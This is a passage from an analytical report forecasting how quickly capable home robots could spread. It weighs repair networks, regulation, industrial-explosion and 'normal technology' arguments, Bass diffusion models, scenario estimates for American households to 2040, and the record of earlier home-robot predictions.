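| 1% | 45% | 0.6 | 600 |
| 4% | 91% | 2.4 | 2,400 |

At $800 a repair, the bottom row comes to about $1,900 a year, close to the $2,000 assumed earlier for NEO after its warranty ends. NEO's three-year warranty is longer than the one year common for American appliances and puts most of the early risk on 1X. Agility includes maintenance in Digit's rent, so its business customers don't have to find their own technicians.

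Repairs would be harder to arrange at the start, when robots are few and far apart. If 10,000 of 1X's NEO robots had a 1% failure rate per joint, the company would have about 16 repairs a day spread over the whole country. It could ship replacements, since NEO is light enough, or sell only in a few cities at first, as Waymo did with its taxis. Once there were a million robots, finding enough technicians would not be difficult.

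Whether a home robot keeps working after its manufacturer fails depends on who takes over its software. Picea acquired all of iRobot in January 2026, a month after iRobot filed for bankruptcy, according to The Gadgeteer's *Why the FCC could make your next robot vacuum harder to buy* (2026), and Roombas kept working. Embodied, which made a $799 talking robot for children called Moxie, ran out of money in late 2024 and warned that the robot would stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners run it themselves.

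A buyer of a $20,000 robot with a five-year life would lose about $900 a year on average if the maker had a one-in-ten chance of failing each year and its robots stopped working when it failed. Renters would avoid most of that loss. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply fully from December 2027, will generally require at least five years of security updates, but a bankrupt company may be unable to provide them.

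The American ban creates a similar problem for foreign robots that are already on sale. The FCC has waived its restrictions on their software updates until at least January 2029, but the waiver doesn't cover hardware changes. A Chinese company could therefore find it hard to fix a badly designed hand on a model it is still allowed to sell.

### Estimated delays

The estimates below are for the extra time between when a capable robot is ready for sale and when it is generally sold or used. The estimates for the standards start from the end of 2026. Where no record exists, the estimates are guesses.

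| Item | Main effect | Added delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for home robots | Raises cost | 0–1 year | Companies can sell without them |
| Standard for balancing robots in workplaces | Limits use | 1½–3½ years | Planned for mid-2028; mid-2030 if it takes as long as the ISO 13482 revision |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Raises cost; can block a model that needs outside assessment | 0–1 year | Guess |
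| EU AI Act | Raises cost | None before August 2028 | Postponed duties |
| Liability and insurance | Raises cost | 0–1 year | Guess |
| US ban on new foreign models | Blocks sales | At least 6 weeks with an exemption, 1–3 years with a new US factory | Husqvarna's approval; past factory conversions |
| Recall after a serious accident | Blocks sales of one model | About 2 years | Peloton |
| Indoor privacy | Limits use | 0–1 year in homes, longer in care | Guess |
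| Repair network | Raises cost; limits sales to some areas | 1–2 years | Guess |
| Failure of a manufacturer | Raises cost | 0–1 year | iRobot's quick sale; Moxie |

Most of these delays would overlap, so adding them up would greatly overstate the total. For example, a company can train technicians while an assessor checks its robot. One to two years seems a reasonable estimate of the combined delay for homes outside the United States, unless there is a serious accident. In the United States, the delay depends mostly on whether American factories can supply enough affordable robots while the ban lasts. Humanoids that work beside employees could be delayed longer than those in homes, because large employers are more likely than families to insist on a finished standard.

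## Which delays would last if robots became capable and cheap

Shortages of skilled people prolonged many past delays. Few engineers knew how to design factories for electric motors, and AT&T needed years to work out how to convert an exchange. If AI could do this kind of work and also control robots, such delays might shrink to a fraction of their historical length. The extra labour would help less where a care home resident prefers a human carer or a flat has no room for a robot.

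### The case for a break with the past

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages by which AI could speed up physical production. In the first, AI that is good at desk work directs human labour. It monitors workers through cameras and microphones they wear, advises them and coordinates large projects. They estimate that this could double the average worker's output, that better-run firms could triple output, and that people leaving desk jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gains and rounding down gives about ten times today's physical output.

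In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, doubling their number in roughly a year. American manufacturers produce about $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment. If they turned all that value into more buildings and equipment, their capital would double in about two years, and better management by AI could cut that to one year. In the last stage, microscopic machines double within days or weeks. That figure comes from the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats, so it is little more than a guess.

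Davidson and Hadshar also expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, because robots would get cheaper to make. If the rate doubled after every three population doublings, the number of robots could rise 512-fold in a little over five years, rather than the nine it would take at a constant rate.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time from more detailed data. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work but production methods stayed as they were in 2017. If g is the fastest possible growth rate and s is the share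 of net output that goes into new capacity, output doubles in about

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{s\,g}\ \text{years}$$

His longer series on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), puts g at 0.79 a year if equipment runs for long hours. Output would then double in under 11 months if all of it went into new capacity, and in about 21 months if half did. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises to tens of millions within a few years.

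For home robots, AI might first design a hand that needs fewer gears and plan the conversion of a car plant. It would then talk newly hired workers through assembling the robots. The first robots would take over those workers' jobs and then help build the next plant. Meanwhile, other copies of the AI would plan new layouts for restaurants and hospitals.

All this requires AI that can control robots well. Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could learn to control robots, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He thinks crude hands would be enough for most work, and notes that amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR, writing in Asterisk, also thought that weak control software was probably a bigger obstacle than weak bodies. The journalist Timothy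 B. Lee doubted that current hands and joints were good or durable enough. Tesla's trouble with hands and gears supports Lee, at least for now.

The argument for explosive growth is also mainly about factories, not homes. The fastest-growing economy Binder describes makes machinery, materials and energy, and few consumer goods. He values a robot's work at $30 an hour around the clock, or about $260,000 a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. A family that used the same robot to save five hours a week, valued at $20 an hour, would gain $5,200 a year. Factories would therefore get about fifty times as much value from each robot and could easily outbid families. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first. An industrial boom could delay home robots for several years before it made them cheap.

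### The case that diffusion would stay slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades. They argue that separate speed limits apply to the invention of AI methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and the wider changes in organizations and laws.

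One limit is that products have to improve through use. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says AI can no longer advance by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Home robots could get stuck because they need many homes to learn in, but few families want one that hasn't learned yet. Narayanan also distinguishes having a tool from using it, citing figures that show about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Even if many people owned robots, they might use them just as little.

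Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace of change. They treat the causes of delay as changeable. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want researchers to ask how to speed up the trials. For home robots, the same approach would mean finding faster ways to write safety standards or to prove that a robot meets them. Institutional reform, rather than better AI, could then shorten delays a lot.

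According to Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), new research ideas take 10–20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. A well-engineered product then takes 20 years or more to reach mass use if it is software, and longer if it is hardware. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years. Hype builds much faster than any of these changes happen, so people who follow it expect results far too early.

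Brooks's main hardware example is the driverless car. He first heard a talk in 1987 about one that drove on a German motorway, and robotaxis are still rare. But most of those years went into making the cars work, so they are weak evidence of how fast a finished machine spreads. The quickest household examples were slightly faster than his rule. Countertop microwaves took 19 years to reach half of American homes and televisions took 15, though dishwashers took about 75. Brooks's figure of 50 years to reshape an economy could also be right even if most homes had a robot much sooner.

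### Where the two sides disagree

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will probably start improving itself within 2–10 years, and that it would then become so capable that their estimates of what AI can't do would no longer matter. In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

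A simple formula helps to show what is at stake. Suppose a delay lasts T years, AI can speed up a fraction f of it, and AI does that part k times faster. If the parts follow one another, the new delay is

$$T'=T\left(1-f+\frac{f}{k}\right)$$

If AI sped up half of a 20-year delay tenfold, 11 years would remain. Speeding up that same half a hundredfold would still leave about ten years, but speeding up nine-tenths of the delay tenfold would leave less than four. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about f, the share of the delay that AI can speed up. Greater intelligence would help a great deal only if it also let AI speed up things that it previously couldn't.

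Binder argues that if AI could do all but one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. This is a good argument about work that more people can share, such as awkward assembly jobs, but it doesn't apply to waiting periods. For example, hiring 20 times as many officials would not cut a two-month public consultation to three days.

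He also calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for forecasting when AI will transform the economy, but a forecast of how fast robots will spread once they are capable is mostly an estimate of those few years.

Binder is more convincing when he compares AI workers to skilled labourers arriving in the economy, rather than to a new machine such as the car. AT&T's switches could do only one part of an operator's job, and machines and people worked together badly. Robots that could do every part of a job would avoid this problem. A new restaurant could be staffed entirely by robots from its first day and would have no cooks to retrain.

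Brooks rejects any suggestion that AI is an exception, and he dismissed a reader's proposal that adoption was getting faster as the "this time is different" mistake. Household products in the United States did spread faster over the twentieth century, so his dismissal is too sweeping. But rising incomes and changes in the mix of products explain nearly all of that acceleration, which leaves no reason to expect another one from AI. Past adoption doesn't rule one out either, because no earlier product could help design its own factory.

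The two sides agree most about dangerous work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, but agrees that diffusion is slow where safety is critical. That delay would apply to a robot that lifts patients or carries hot pans, but hardly to one that folds towels in a closed laundry room.

### Ten delays compared

The table shows how better robots, lower prices and abundant AI labour would affect each delay. Abundant AI labour here means cheap AI that can do as much design, planning and office work as anyone wants. The entries are judgements based on past cases.

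| Delay | Better robots | Lower prices | Abundant AI labour | What sets the minimum | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | End it | No help | Speeds up research | Trials on real hardware | Postpones adoption |
| Factory capacity | Help, once robots build robots | No help; demand rises | Speeds up design and planning | Time to build plants and expand gear supply | Postpones adoption |
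| Price | Justify a higher price | End it | Cuts design and management costs | Materials, energy and repairs | Postpones adoption; excludes some poor households |
| Workplace redesign | Help, if robots fit existing rooms | Help a little | Speeds up planning and training | Time for staff to change how they work | Postpones adoption |
| Replacement of old equipment | Help, if robots can use it | Make scrapping worthwhile sooner | Makes refits cheaper | Remaining value of the old equipment | Postpones adoption |
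| Approval and liability | Help, through fewer accidents | No help | Speeds up paperwork and analysis | Votes, consultations and court cases | Postpones adoption, unless a ban is permanent |
| Repair networks | Help, through fewer breakdowns | Make replacement easier | Guides untrained people through repairs | Delivery of parts | Postpones adoption |
| Fear | Help | No help | No help | Time to build up a safe record | Mostly postpones adoption |
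| Preference for people | Help a little | Persuade some people | Uncertain | People's tastes | Lowers the final level |
| Space in the home | Help, if robots are small or fold up | No help | Helps slowly, through new housing | Size of existing homes | Lowers the final level |

Abundant AI labour would help with eight of the ten delays, all except fear and the preference for people. But some delays have minimum times that more intelligence can't remove. Suppose a company wants to know whether a robot's joints will last five years at three hours a day, or 5,475 hours. Running the robot nonstop for that many hours takes seven and a half months, and testing a thousand robots at once takes just as long. If a finger wears out in the sixth month, the engineers have to redesign it and start again. They could save time by testing under heavier loads, but they would have to show that the heavier test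 predicts ordinary wear.

Repair could improve even before robots can fix each other, because AI could guide untrained people through it. An owner could point a phone at a robot's jammed hand and follow spoken instructions for replacing it. This would help most in the early years, when technicians are scarce. But it would not make up for poor manufacturing. Lee gives the example of a robot that nobody would find worth buying because it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor.

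Brooks is more pessimistic about price than the evidence warrants. In a Newsweek interview summarized in *The Myth Buster*, he argued that robots that lift things could become perhaps twice as efficient but not four times, so their price would not fall exponentially. But electricity is a tiny part of the cost of running a robot, and most of the price comes from parts and manufacturing. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with basic models at about $1,600. These machines are simpler, and a robot with good hands will cost much more, but prices can evidently fall a long way without any gain in lifting efficiency. Brooks is right that prices will stop falling at some point, because robots will always need metal, motors and batteries.

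AI labour would change families' budgets as well as robot prices, but it isn't clear whether those budgets would grow or shrink. Binder thinks factories might hire more people during the boom, which would raise wages and make an hour saved on housework worth more. A reader of his series worried that robots would push wages down while the boom raised the prices of energy and materials. Many families would then have more time for housework and less money for a robot, even if robots were cheap by today's standards.

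### Postponed sales and lower ceilings

A delay shifts the adoption curve later, whereas a permanent limit lowers K, the ceiling at which ownership levels off. The two can look the same in the early years.

Suppose a quarter of households in one country never want a robot, the same share that told Altman Solon they would not buy one at any price. In a second country only a tenth refuse, but slow approval delays adoption by five years. If both adoption curves have the steepness used earlier (r = 0.34), the second country stays behind until about 15 years after the first passes a tenth of its ceiling. It then overtakes the first and eventually has robots in 90% of homes, compared with 75% in the first. Delays therefore matter more than ceilings in forecasts for 2035, but less in forecasts for 2060.

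Surveys can't show which refusals are permanent. Fear of being hurt would probably fade if robots worked safely for years. The wish for human company seems more likely to last, particularly in care. Even Binder thinks people may want other people to keep babysitting and singing. He adds that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, so some families might accept a robot they didn't want because they could no longer afford a carer. But if robots took over factories and warehouses, many more people would look for care work, which could hold down the price of human care.

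Small homes limit robot ownership more than robot use. A cleaning company's robot could visit a dozen flats a week that have no room for their own. Laundries could collect clothes and have robots fold them, much as commercial laundries took in washing before good washing machines were common. If these services became very cheap, fewer people would need a robot at home. The share of homes with a robot might then level off well below the share with a washing machine, even with robots doing most of the laundry.

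### Competition between firms and countries

A business may have to adopt robots sooner than it would like if its competitors use them. Suppose that for every $100 of sales, an ordinary restaurant spends $30 on wages and $60 on food and other running costs, and the remaining $10 is its return on a kitchen it has already paid for. A new robot restaurant spends $10 on wages, the same $60 on running costs and $15 on its more expensive kitchen, so it can sell the same meals for $85. The old restaurant loses cash at any price below $90, so it has to convert or close.

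If robots saved only $10 in wages instead of $20, the new restaurant would have to charge $95. The old one could match that and stay open for years with a lower return. Competition therefore shortens the replacement cycle only when robots save a lot of money. Restaurants whose customers will pay extra for human service could also wait longer to switch.

Binder similarly argues that if one American state banned robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and that a country that refused them would soon fall behind its rivals in industry and weapons. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* (2026), he expects output to double about every year even under heavy regulation. One reader of his series asked who would buy so much, since people want only so many cars. Another replied that an arms race doesn't depend on consumer demand.

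That reply also shows why competition between countries would do less to speed the adoption of home robots. A country doesn't lose industrial or military strength when families do their own housework, so its government could keep strict rules for homes while relaxing them for factories. Care homes are more likely to be an exception, because a government that can't find enough care workers has a strong reason to relax minimum staffing rules like Japan's.

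Rivalry between countries can also create delays, as the American ban on new foreign robot models shows. But countries that let robots in early would produce safety records, and other governments that trusted those records could use them to approve robots faster. A million home robots working three hours a day would accumulate about 1.1 billion hours in a year, enough to measure how often even rare accidents happen.

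## Testing the forecasts with adoption curves

A yearly forecast of robot ownership has to combine when robots become capable, how many of them factories build, and how fast families buy them. To estimate how fast families buy, marketing researchers usually start with a formula that Frank Bass published in 1969.

### The Bass model

Bass assumed that some people buy a new product on their own initiative, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and that others buy because people around them already have it. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write the model as

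$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(1-F)(p+qF)$$

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. The innovation coefficient, p, measures independent buying, and the imitation coefficient, q, measures the influence of existing owners. Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. When a tenth of eventual buyers own the product, each of the others has about a 7% chance per year of buying it, and this rises to about 22% when half own it.

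If nobody owns the product at launch, the share after t years is

$$F(t)=\frac{p\left(1-e^{-(p+q)t}\right)}{p+q\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

Multiplying F by m, the eventual market, gives the number of owners. Half the eventual market owns the product after

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(2+q/p)}{p+q}\ \text{years}$$

With q at 0.38, that takes 6.6 years if p is 0.03 and 15.6 years if p is 0.001. A shortage of independent buyers at the start can therefore add nine years, even if owners are equally persuasive in both cases.

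Hauser, Tellis and Griffin (2006), in *Research on Innovation*, report average values from past studies for the two parameters of the Bass adoption model. They put p, the tendency to adopt independently of others, at about 0.03, and q, the influence of earlier adopters, at about 0.4. If the home robot follows these averages, it would reach half of its eventual adopters six or seven years after launch.

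### Why early sales are a poor guide

Once robots are on sale, a forecaster could try to estimate p, q and m from the sales figures. But as with the logistic curve, very different markets can look the same at first. The table compares a small market, where 10 million households will eventually buy a robot and p is 0.01, with a large one, where 100 million will buy and p is 0.001. In both, q is 0.38.

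| Years after launch | Owners in the small market | Owners in the large market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121,000 | 122,000 |
| 3 | 539,000 | 557,000 |
| 5 | 1.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 5.5 million | 10.4 million |
| 20 | 9.8 million | 84 million |

After three years the two markets differ by about 3%. IDC's and Omdia's counts of humanoids shipped in 2025 differed by much more.

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved that nobody can estimate the market size m without bias until roughly m^(2/3) people have bought. For a market of 100 million, that is about 215,000 buyers. If adoption depends almost entirely on imitation, this point comes about two-thirds of the way from launch to peak sales. In this market, reaching it would take under two years. But the proof assumes that the Bass model is exactly right and that the forecaster already knows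 the imitation rate q and the initial rate of independent buying, so in practice the wait would be longer. Reliable outside information about the market's size would shorten it. For robots, that information would have to come from surveys of people who mostly have never used one.

Real estimates also err in a consistent direction. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* covers twelve innovations and a set of simulated products. The estimated market size, m, was often close to the number of people who had already bought the product, and it rose as more people bought. In realistic conditions, the usual method can underestimate m by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. A curve fitted to the first few years of robot sales would probably show growth that is too fast, towards a market that is too small.

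Home solar panels are a useful test because, like home robots, they are expensive. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass curve fitted to early installations missed later quarterly adoption by 47% on average. A model of individual households choosing between buying now and waiting missed by 16%. That favours the threshold approach over word of mouth, but the threshold approach needs data on individual buyers, and robot makers have published almost none.

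Before a launch there are no sales to fit, so forecasters often use the adoption curves of similar products, as Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) explain in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*. They add that published forecasts rarely include a range of uncertainty. The available curves also skew towards successful products, because a product that flopped leaves no adoption curve. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, 81% of eventual buyers own a product after ten years. If one in three similar products flopped and sold almost nothing, the average across all of them would be 54%.

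The average coefficients seem to predict adoption that is too fast, even for products that succeeded. If half of all homes eventually buy, predicted ownership reaches 1.7% within a year of launch, but Golder and Tellis's postwar products took about six years to get that far. Many sales records probably begin only when a product is already selling well, which would make p look too high. The average coefficients also predict that robot vacuums would have reached 97% of their ceiling by 2017, but production was still doubling every three and a half years in 2025.

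Hauser and colleagues point out that the Bass model needs data from both the takeoff and the later slowdown in sales. By the time a forecaster has both, most of the growth the model would be used to predict has already happened.

### A forecast from product ratings

In *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) tried to predict ownership without sales figures. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults about 65 consumer technologies, from smart televisions to window-cleaning robots. Respondents listed the ones their household owned. For some of the products they recognized, they also rated how useful, enjoyable and easy to use people in general found the product, and how much other people's opinions encouraged its use. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, later rated the same products.

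To test the method, Vartanova and colleagues left out one technology at a time, fitted their model to the other 64, and predicted how many people owned the missing one.

| Information used | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Years since launch | 14.4 |
| Years since launch and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Years since launch and GPT-5.5 ratings | 7.5 |
| Years since launch and Opus 4.7 ratings | 7.1 |

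The language models may have done better partly through hindsight, since by 2026 it was clear which products had caught on. Vartanova and colleagues compared older and newer versions of the models and found no sign of this, but they couldn't test for it on the 65 products.

The ratings did not help predict how ownership changed between 2022 and 2025. A prediction based only on a product's age and its 2022 ownership was off by about 2.6 points, and adding ratings made almost no difference. Ownership of most products barely changed, so this was a weak test. Still, it gives no evidence that ratings can predict the speed of adoption, which matters most for a robot forecast.

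Vartanova and colleagues then predicted that ownership of 1X's NEO in 2027 would be 1.04% using Opus 4.7's ratings, or 0.44% using GPT-5.5's. In a country of about 135 million households, that would be 1.4 million or 590,000 homes.

1X plans to build far fewer than that. If it made 10,000 NEOs in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027, and sold every one to a different American household, NEO would be in 0.08% of homes. The lower prediction is five times that and the higher one nearly thirteen times. The model doesn't include factory output, and Vartanova and colleagues left out price so that they could use the model before a product's price is set. Most of the 65 products cost far less than $20,000.

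Predictions this small are also within the survey's noise. In 2022, 1.0% of respondents said their household owned a "robot nanny", and in 2025 0.3% did. The respondents were online volunteers who seem to own more gadgets than most people. About 25% of them had a robot vacuum in 2025, compared with 10–20% in most other estimates. The predictions for NEO amount to "very few homes" and are too imprecise to distinguish 0.4% from 1%.

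### Ownership in 2030, 2035 and 2040

The calculation below makes separate estimates for factories and households and uses the lower one. It counts general-purpose robots of any shape and allows one per household.

On the supply side, N is the number of robots in American homes at the end of year t, Q is world output that year, a is the share of output that goes to American homes, and δ is the share of existing robots scrapped each year:

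$$N_t=(1-\delta)\,N_{t-1}+a\,Q_t$$

On the demand side, the share of homes that want a robot and can afford one is K × F(t − t₀), where F is the Bass curve, K is its ceiling and t₀ is the date when a capable home robot goes on general sale. With H households, the ownership share is

$$S_t=\min\left(\frac{N_t}{H},\ K\,F(t-t_0)\right)$$

A few enthusiasts will buy robots that still need regular help, so demand never falls below 0.2% of homes. 1X would reach about that share of homes in three years if it sold 100,000 NEOs a year to American families.

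| Input | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots become capable in homes | January 2029 | January 2033 | January 2038 |
| Further delay for approval and repair networks | None | 1 year | 2 years |
| World output, 2026 | 54,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| World output, 2030 | 5.6 million | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| World output, 2035 | 100 million | 10 million | 1.5 million |
| World output, 2040 | 300 million | 50 million | 5 million |
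| Share of output going to US homes (a) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Robots scrapped each year (δ) | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Homes that would eventually buy (K) | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| Independent buying (p) | 0.03 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| Imitation (q) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Homes that would buy a less capable robot | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| US households (H) | 135 million | 135 million | 135 million |

Output grows by a constant percentage between the years shown, and N starts at zero at the end of 2026.

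The capability dates are the middle and the two ends of the Metaculus range for a reliable household robot, rounded to the nearest January. In the fast scenario, output reaches a rate of 10 million a year by December 2030, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible. That is still well below a simple extension of the 2022–2025 trend, which would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031. The middle and slow figures for 2030 come from IDC and Smart Analytics Global. All output figures after 2030 are guesses.

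If 62% of robots went to homes, as Bank of America expects by 2060, and Americans bought a sixth of those, American homes would get about 10% of all robots produced. The other cases assume half that share, because businesses can outbid families and the United States has banned new foreign models. The ownership ceiling in the fast case excludes the quarter of people who told Altman Solon they wouldn't buy a robot at any price. The ceiling in the slow case is the top of the usual range for robot vacuums. With the middle value of p, ownership reaches 1.7% six years after launch, which matches Golder and Tellis's average.

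| Case | End of | Supply limit | Demand | Homes with a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2030 | 0.6% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Fast | 2035 | 15% | 41% | 15% |
| Fast | 2040 | 73% | 68% | 68% |
| Middle | 2030 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Middle | 2035 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 2040 | 4.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Slow | 2030 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Slow | 2035 | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Slow | 2040 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

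By 2040, the number of homes with robots ranges from 270,000 to 92 million across the three cases. The cases are much closer in 2030, when fewer than one home in a hundred has a robot even in the fast case.

In the fast case, limited factory output holds back adoption for most of the 2030s. The result for 2040 is probably too high, because a family that can't get a robot can't recommend one to its neighbours, and the formula doesn't account for this. Ownership would also have to climb from 10% to 50% of homes in a little over four years, about as fast as television did and faster than any housework machine has.

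In the middle case, doubling the share of robots sent to American homes would not change ownership in 2040, because families would already be buying fewer robots than were available. Raising the ceiling on ownership from 50% to 75% of homes would lift the 2040 figure from 2.5% to 3.8%. If capable robots went on sale five years earlier, demand would reach about 14% of homes, but the assumed factories could supply only 4.7%. Manufacturers would presumably expand sooner, so ownership would be somewhere between the two.

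Much of the gap between the cases comes from their different dates for when robots become capable. A tenth of homes would own a capable robot about 6 years after one goes on general sale in the fast case, 11 years after in the middle case and 16 years after in the slow case. Microwaves reached a tenth of homes 12 years after the first popular countertop model.

### Which forecasts fit which case

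The Metaculus estimate of 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic work before 2031 fits only the fast case. In that case, factories build about 8 million robots from 2027 to 2030, and more than two-fifths of them would have to go to homes worldwide. In the middle case, factories build 1.4 million robots for all purposes.

Meeting the manufacturers' targets would also require something like the fast case. If 1X reached its goal of making more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, its output alone would be about equal to the whole world's that year in the middle case. Todd's billion robots a year exceeds even the fast case, which reaches 300 million in 2040.

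No single case fits Bank of America's forecasts. The bank expects 1.2 million shipments in 2030, which is between the middle and fast cases. It expects humanoids to arrive in homes in the 2040s, which fits the middle case, where ownership passes 10% in late 2044. But it also forecasts 1.9 billion humanoids in homes by 2060, enough for 83% of today's households worldwide to have one each. That share is above the fast case's ceiling for the United States, where far more families could afford one. Some homes might have several robots, but the bank's total still looks too high unless robots become very cheap.

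Macquarie expects humanoids to start entering homes between the late 2030s and the 2050s, which falls between the middle and slow cases. Berg Insight's forecast of 26 million a year by 2040 also falls between them. Smart Analytics Global expects no real mass market for household humanoids within five years, which is compatible with all three cases.

### Earlier predictions of home robots

Forecasters have been predicting a robot in every home for more than twenty years. In the best-known version, *A Robot in Every Home*, Gates (2007) compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s. Despite the title, he set no date and wrote that nobody could say when, or even if, robotics would reach critical mass.

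Gates imagined an office worker using a computer to monitor robots that cleaned the floor, mowed the lawn, folded laundry and brought food and medicine to a bedridden parent. Families can now buy robots for the floor and the lawn, but not ones that do the other jobs reliably. He was right that most home robots would be special-purpose devices that don't look human, and that sensors would get cheap. The price of laser range finders had already fallen from about $10,000 to $2,000 when he wrote, and robot vacuums costing a few hundred dollars now use laser sensors. Cheap sensors were enough for robots to navigate a room, but not to handle clothes.

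Other forecasters did give dates, and the Korea Herald (2003) collected several from Japan, South Korea and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. South Korea's information ministry kept changing its target date for a robot in every home. Gates gives it as 2013, the New York Times' *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* (2006) as 2015 to 2020, and UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) as 2020.

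| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi Research Institute, 2003 | At least one robot in each household by 2020 | Missed |
| IFR, 2003 | Service robots worth $24.3 billion in 2010 | Far too high |
| South Korea's commerce ministry, 2003 | Service robots worth $70 billion in 2010 | Far too high |
| UN Economic Commission for Europe and IFR, 2004 | 4.1 million domestic robots in use by the end of 2007 | About the right size |
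| South Korea's information ministry, 2006 | A robot in every home by 2013, or by 2020 | Missed |
| Japanese Robot Association, about 2006 | Personal robots worth over $50 billion a year by 2025 | Probably about four times too high |
| Juniper Research, 2015 | Robots in more than 10% of US homes by 2020 | Roughly right, counting robot vacuums |

The market forecasts for 2010 included robots for businesses, so home robot sales alone can't show whether they were right. But even in 2021, iRobot's revenue was only $1.56 billion. As a rough estimate, 2025's 33 million wheeled robots were worth about $13 billion at an assumed $400 each, and humanoids added less than half a billion.

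South Korea's failure is the most instructive because its robots were supposed to be cheap. UPI reported that the ministry would test them in 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens, at prices of $1,000 to $2,000. The robots ran on wheels, did most of their computing over the internet, and were meant to clean, look after pets, read to children and identify visitors. The government had some reason for confidence because it had helped get broadband into 72% of homes. But broadband gave people things they already wanted, while the robots could do little housework beyond cleaning floors, and a low price and government support did not make up for that.

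The most accurate forecasts covered simple machines already on sale, and only the next three to five years. The IFR expected seven million more personal robots by 2008, on top of two million in 2004, which was plausible given the Roomba's early sales. Predictions that every home would have a robot failed, even if robot vacuums count as robots.

IDC and Morgan Stanley have revised their forecasts upward, which suggests that some recent short-range forecasts were too low. The revisions mostly reflect sales to laboratories, stage shows and businesses, so they are weak evidence about homes.

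Rodney Brooks has kept the most careful public record of his forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and every January he marks them as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had been slightly too optimistic overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 considered him very pessimistic. His conclusion warrants some caution because he marks his own predictions.

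In 2018, Brooks predicted that nobody would sell a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, before 2030, or an affordable one before 2035. NEO is already on sale, but an operator still controls it, so it may not count as a counterexample. Brooks has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that seem to have arrived early but have people working behind the scenes.

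Brooks's clearest underestimate was of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. He made no specific prediction about it, but he admits he didn't foresee its total launches growing from 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. He puts that growth at 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. If humanoid output grew at the same rate from 2026, it would reach about 5 million a year in 2040, the figure in the slow case. The fast case requires growth of 85% a year for 14 years. Humanoids are far easier to mass-produce than rockets, and their shipments have recently grown much faster than 85% a year, but from a tiny base.

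Brooks also predicts that, even after 2036, robot hands in everyday use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands. He expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. If he is right about both, the United States will probably be closer to the slow case than the middle one, unless wheeled robots with simple hands are good enough for housework.
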